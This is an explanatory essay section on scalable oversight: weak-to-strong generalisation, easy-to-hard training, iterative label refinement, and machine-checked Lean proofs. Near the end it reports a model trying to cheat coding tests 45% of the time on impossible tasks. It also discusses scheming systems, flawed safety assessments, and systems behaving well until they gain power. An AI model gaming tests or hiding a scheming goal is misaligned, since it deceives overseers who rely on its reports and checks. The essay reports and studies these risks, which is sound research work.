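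In both fact-checking and the timed reading test, the judge lacks information that they could use if they had it. A quotation from the story can show any careful reader what a character did. But a quotation from a statute may not settle a legal question for someone who doesn't know how courts interpret the wording or which other rules apply. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but gave no consistent benefit without hidden information. The hidden-text results suggest that debaters can pass on facts, but they don't show that a short exchange can replace years of training.

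Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested both kinds of task using an AI that divided each question into parts, asked people to answer the parts it was unsure of, and combined the answers. On difficult questions, this raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on QuALITY but lowered it by about 42 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It raised accuracy by 18 points on Humanity's Last Exam, another set of expert-level questions. These figures are rough because the test had only 122 questions from eight datasets. No domain experts took part for comparison.

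## How can a system be trained on tasks that even experts cannot judge reliably?

Assistance is meant to bring lay people's judgements up to expert level, but experts themselves do poorly on some tasks. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* that used 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft's diagnostic system and a group of general physicians each started with a short description of a patient, asked questions, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. The system was right 83% of the time. Physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time and those without them 22%, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026).

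A hospital could probably find better judges than the physicians in this study. Specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the study did not include them. The physicians it did include might also compare two diagnoses better than a score of 36% suggests, because recognising the right diagnosis is easier than thinking of it. But once a developer has hired the best available expert, more money will not buy more accurate labels.

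Without reference diagnoses, we would not know that the physicians did badly, and even reference diagnoses can be wrong. The study also used 325 emergency cases, on which the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians who reviewed 71 cases from that dataset corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses. If the unreviewed references were wrong as often, a perfect diagnostician would score about 82%. The error rate across the whole dataset may be lower, since reviewers may have picked doubtful cases.

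Many tasks have no known answer, such as judging whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe. For these tasks, a developer can train on the feedback people can give and hope the system learns more than its supervisors know, or look for a check that doesn't depend on human judgement.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied the first possibility in 2023, in work they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor, trained a much stronger model on its labels, and measured whether the strong model became more accurate than its supervisor. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

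performance gap recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with gold labels − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 75% accuracy when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on gold labels. The strong model has recovered 15 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, or 50%. A result of 0% means it matched its supervisor, and a negative result means it did worse.

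On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. As a reward model, it recovered only about a tenth, which is discouraging for RLHF.

The formula needs gold labels to calculate the ceiling and the supervisor's accuracy, so researchers can use it only on tasks with known answers. They have to assume that the result carries over to tasks where nobody knows the answers.

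### Which errors does the stronger model copy?

A model can outperform its supervisor because it learns patterns, and random mistakes don't form a pattern. Suppose a supervisor answers many yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy. Suppose also that the model can identify each question's type, starts with no bias toward either answer, and learns to give whichever answer the supervisor's labels favour for that type. The model's accuracy depends on how the supervisor's mistakes are distributed across the types.

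| Supervisor's mistakes | Supervisor's accuracy | Strong model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of questions of every type | 80% | 100% |
| 40% of one type, which makes up half the questions | 80% | 100% |
| 60% of one type, which makes up a third of the questions | 80% | 67% |
| Every question of one type, which makes up a fifth of the questions | 80% | 80% |

In the third row, the strong model does worse than its supervisor. The supervisor labels 40% of the difficult questions correctly, but the strong model learns the majority label and gets all of them wrong. The same thing happens when more annotators vote on a misleading question, except that here the model averages the labels across similar questions.

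The strong model can avoid copying its supervisor's mistake if it learned the correct rule from its original training text, because that rule may be easier for it to pick up than the mistake. Burns and colleagues tried to use this by adding a training term that rewards the strong model for keeping its own confident answers when they conflict with the labels. On language tasks, this raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%. The term would do harm if the model were confidently wrong.

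They also warned that a small model's mistakes may be harder for a strong model to copy than a person's. Language models learn from human writing, which contains human misconceptions. A strong model trained to predict a doctor's labels may already have picked up from that writing how doctors confuse two probabilities, and could learn to reproduce the confusion from a few examples.

### Learning from easier tasks

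In easy-to-hard training, the labels are accurate but the questions are easier than the ones the developer cares about. For example, a developer could train a system on diagnoses that doctors can confirm with a biopsy and then use it for conditions that have no definitive test.

In a 2024 paper, Hase and colleagues trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, using several definitions of difficulty, such as school grade. The models often did about as well on the hard questions as models trained on hard questions. This may be because the models already had much of the knowledge they needed, and training on easy questions taught them to use it.

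A system trained on easy tasks may learn a shortcut that works on them but fails on hard ones. For example, among diseases with a definitive test, the diagnosis that best fits a textbook description may nearly always be right. A system that learned to choose diagnoses this way would do very well on confirmed cases but might do badly on disorders that no textbook describes well.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes why it is hard to detect when training on tasks with known answers fails to carry over to tasks that experts can't judge reliably. Its example is a system that has to design experiments to reveal whether an AI model is honest. A developer could instead train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are already known. But if those tests don't measure honesty well,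 the system may learn the wrong skill, and checking the experiments it designs would require the reliable judgement that experts lack.

Bowkis and colleagues are also sceptical that training on more and more tasks with checkable answers will make systems good at everything else. They argue that models' success at writing, which has no answer key, is little evidence about tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because people can recognise good writing reliably enough to train on. The studies of general readers and MFA graduates suggest that even the example of writing is less clear-cut than Bowkis and colleagues assume.

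### Replacing bad demonstrations

When a task is hard, people may make bad comparisons and write bad demonstrations (the example answers that a model learns to imitate before RLHF). In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) asked what a developer should do when both are unreliable.

In most of the experiments, a small model stood in for the unreliable person. It learned from correct answers to half of the questions, then wrote demonstrations for the other half. A second small model learned to compare answers. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, and the stronger models had 7 billion or 70 billion parameters. In all four combinations of task and model, the stronger model outperformed the small model whose demonstrations it had imitated, but did much worse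 than a model trained on correct demonstrations.

The usual next step is preference optimisation, but the method used in this study, DPO, brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the penalty was weak, the model learned the supervisor's mistakes, and when it was strong, the model could not change enough to unlearn the errors in the demonstrations. DPO did improve the model when the comparisons were always correct, so the training method was not the only problem.

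Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it has not seen, so that it cannot simply repeat the mistakes it memorised.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
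4. Replace a demonstration when the supervisor prefers the new answer, starting with the most confident choices and changing at most 15% of the dataset.
5. Train a fresh model on the updated demonstrations, and repeat.

Each round starts again from the original pretrained model, so the new model does not inherit errors from the previous round's training. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. The middle row shows the variant that did best after four rounds, out of three published variants of DPO designed to handle unreliable comparisons.

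| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO adjusted for random errors | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The difference of 3.8 points after four rounds is modest, but refinement also beat DPO on the other tasks. The researchers also helped DPO by giving it only the 15% of comparisons in which the supervisor was most confident. When it used all of them, its accuracy after the first round was about 32%. Adjusting for random errors helped little, and Ye and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the supervisor's errors were systematic.

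Refinement can't correct systematic errors in the comparisons either. Suppose 400 of 1,000 demonstrations are correct and, independently, so are 400 of the new answers. In 240 cases only the new answer is correct, and in another 240 only the old one is. A supervisor who chooses correctly 60% of the time will add 144 correct answers and throw out 96, for a net gain of 48. One who chooses correctly 40% of the time, perhaps because of a shared error, will cause a net loss of 48.

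Ye and colleagues write that the data will improve as long as the supervisor chooses the better answer more than half the time. That is true in this example, but being right more than half the time isn't enough when the existing demonstrations are much better than the new answers. If 900 demonstrations and only 600 new answers were correct, a supervisor who is right 60% of the time would add 36 correct answers and throw out 144. The limit of 15% per round would slow the damage but not prevent it. The method therefore suits tasks where people write poor answers but can still recognise better ones.

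The researchers also tested refinement with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described a forest missing from maps. Another worker replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine learning method of that name. Over two rounds, refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter model more than DPO did.

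This is weaker evidence about tasks that experts cannot judge reliably. The results most resembled the simulations with bad demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so Ye and colleagues think the workers could still compare answers fairly well under time pressure. GPT-4o judged the final models, and any bias towards AI-written text would have favoured the method that replaced human text with a model's. All the models are small or old by current standards, and the researchers did not test RLHF with a separate reward model.

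### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a developer can sometimes check an answer without human judgement. Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof follows from explicit rules, so a computer can check it. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI system Claude. It is 17 million lines long, and one person reading a line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to finish it.

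Mathematicians confirmed it in a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that had to be true:

- The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory and Lean had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
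- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Only the first of these needs mathematical judgement, and although it concerns a short statement rather than a 17-million-line proof, it is still essential. The hypothesis says where a function called the zeta function can equal zero. If someone had mistakenly defined a zeta function that never equals zero, the formal statement would be trivially true, and every checker would accept a proof that showed nothing about the real zeta function.

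It is also possible to cheat by assuming a proof's conclusion as an axiom. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked for this, among other things, and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the whole exported proof in under half an hour.

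A system can earn a reward for a proof that no expert could have judged by reading, because a proof checker accepts only valid steps. Nobody has to understand the argument first, and a persuasive style earns the system nothing. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote of presenting the complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

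Computers can check other kinds of work, usually less completely. A program's tests cover only some of its possible inputs, and a system can learn to pass them without doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when the coding task was impossible. Developers can also prove that a program has a certain property, such as never showing one customer another's data, but the proof doesn't protect against a danger that nobody thought to specify. For most of the patient's questions in earlier sections, such as whether an explanation of cancer surgery is clear and considerate, there is no formal statement to prove.

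### Questions that remain matters of judgement

Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and those without them "fuzzy". Proving a stated theorem, for example, is a crisp task. They focus on fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and their main example is AI safety research.

Some researchers hope to hand over much of this work to AI agents, with each generation of systems helping to establish that the next is safe. People would have to judge the agents' overall assessment of whether the new system is scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

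One response is to divide the assessment into smaller questions, as several kinds of scalable oversight do. Some of these questions have clear answers, such as whether the code for an experiment ran correctly, but others are as hard to judge as the original. Suppose researchers have deliberately trained a small model to scheme and found a method that detects the scheming. Someone must still decide how much this reveals about a larger model that might have learned to scheme in another way. Experts may disagree, and a mistake here could undermine the whole assessment even if every calculation were correct. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task helps when the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but say that nobody yet knows how far this holds for safety research.

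Putting the answers back together is also difficult because their uncertainties are related. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system schemes, before ten studies all find no sign of scheming. A sound study always clears an honest system, but it also clears a scheming one half the time. Each study has a 20% chance of resting on a false assumption, in which case it clears every system.

| How the assumptions are related | Chance that the system schemes after ten clear results |
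|---|---|
| Each study relies on a different assumption | 0.6% |
| All ten rely on the same assumption | 17% |

Each study on its own is equally trustworthy in both cases. A reviewer who checked the studies one at a time and accurately reported the 20% doubt about each could still underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 30. According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate does not solve this because it breaks a claim down into a deductive argument and has no good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that share a weakness.

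They expect the problem to be worse when AI agents do the research. Agents built from the same model may make the same mistakes, and training on human approval favours whichever mistakes reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the system being examined.

Science has often recovered from errors of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on correcting mistakes this way, because the experiment that exposes a mistaken assessment might be the release of a dangerous system.

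Their paper is an argument with no new experiments, so it does not show how often such errors would occur or how large they would be. A developer might also release a system gradually and learn from minor failures, but this would not work against a system that behaved well until it had more power.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem with research projects that finished after a model's training data ended. Researchers would know how each project turned out but the model would not, so they could test whether a method of supervision leads people to the right conclusion. But a method that works on these questions, which human researchers were able to settle, may still fail on questions they cannot.
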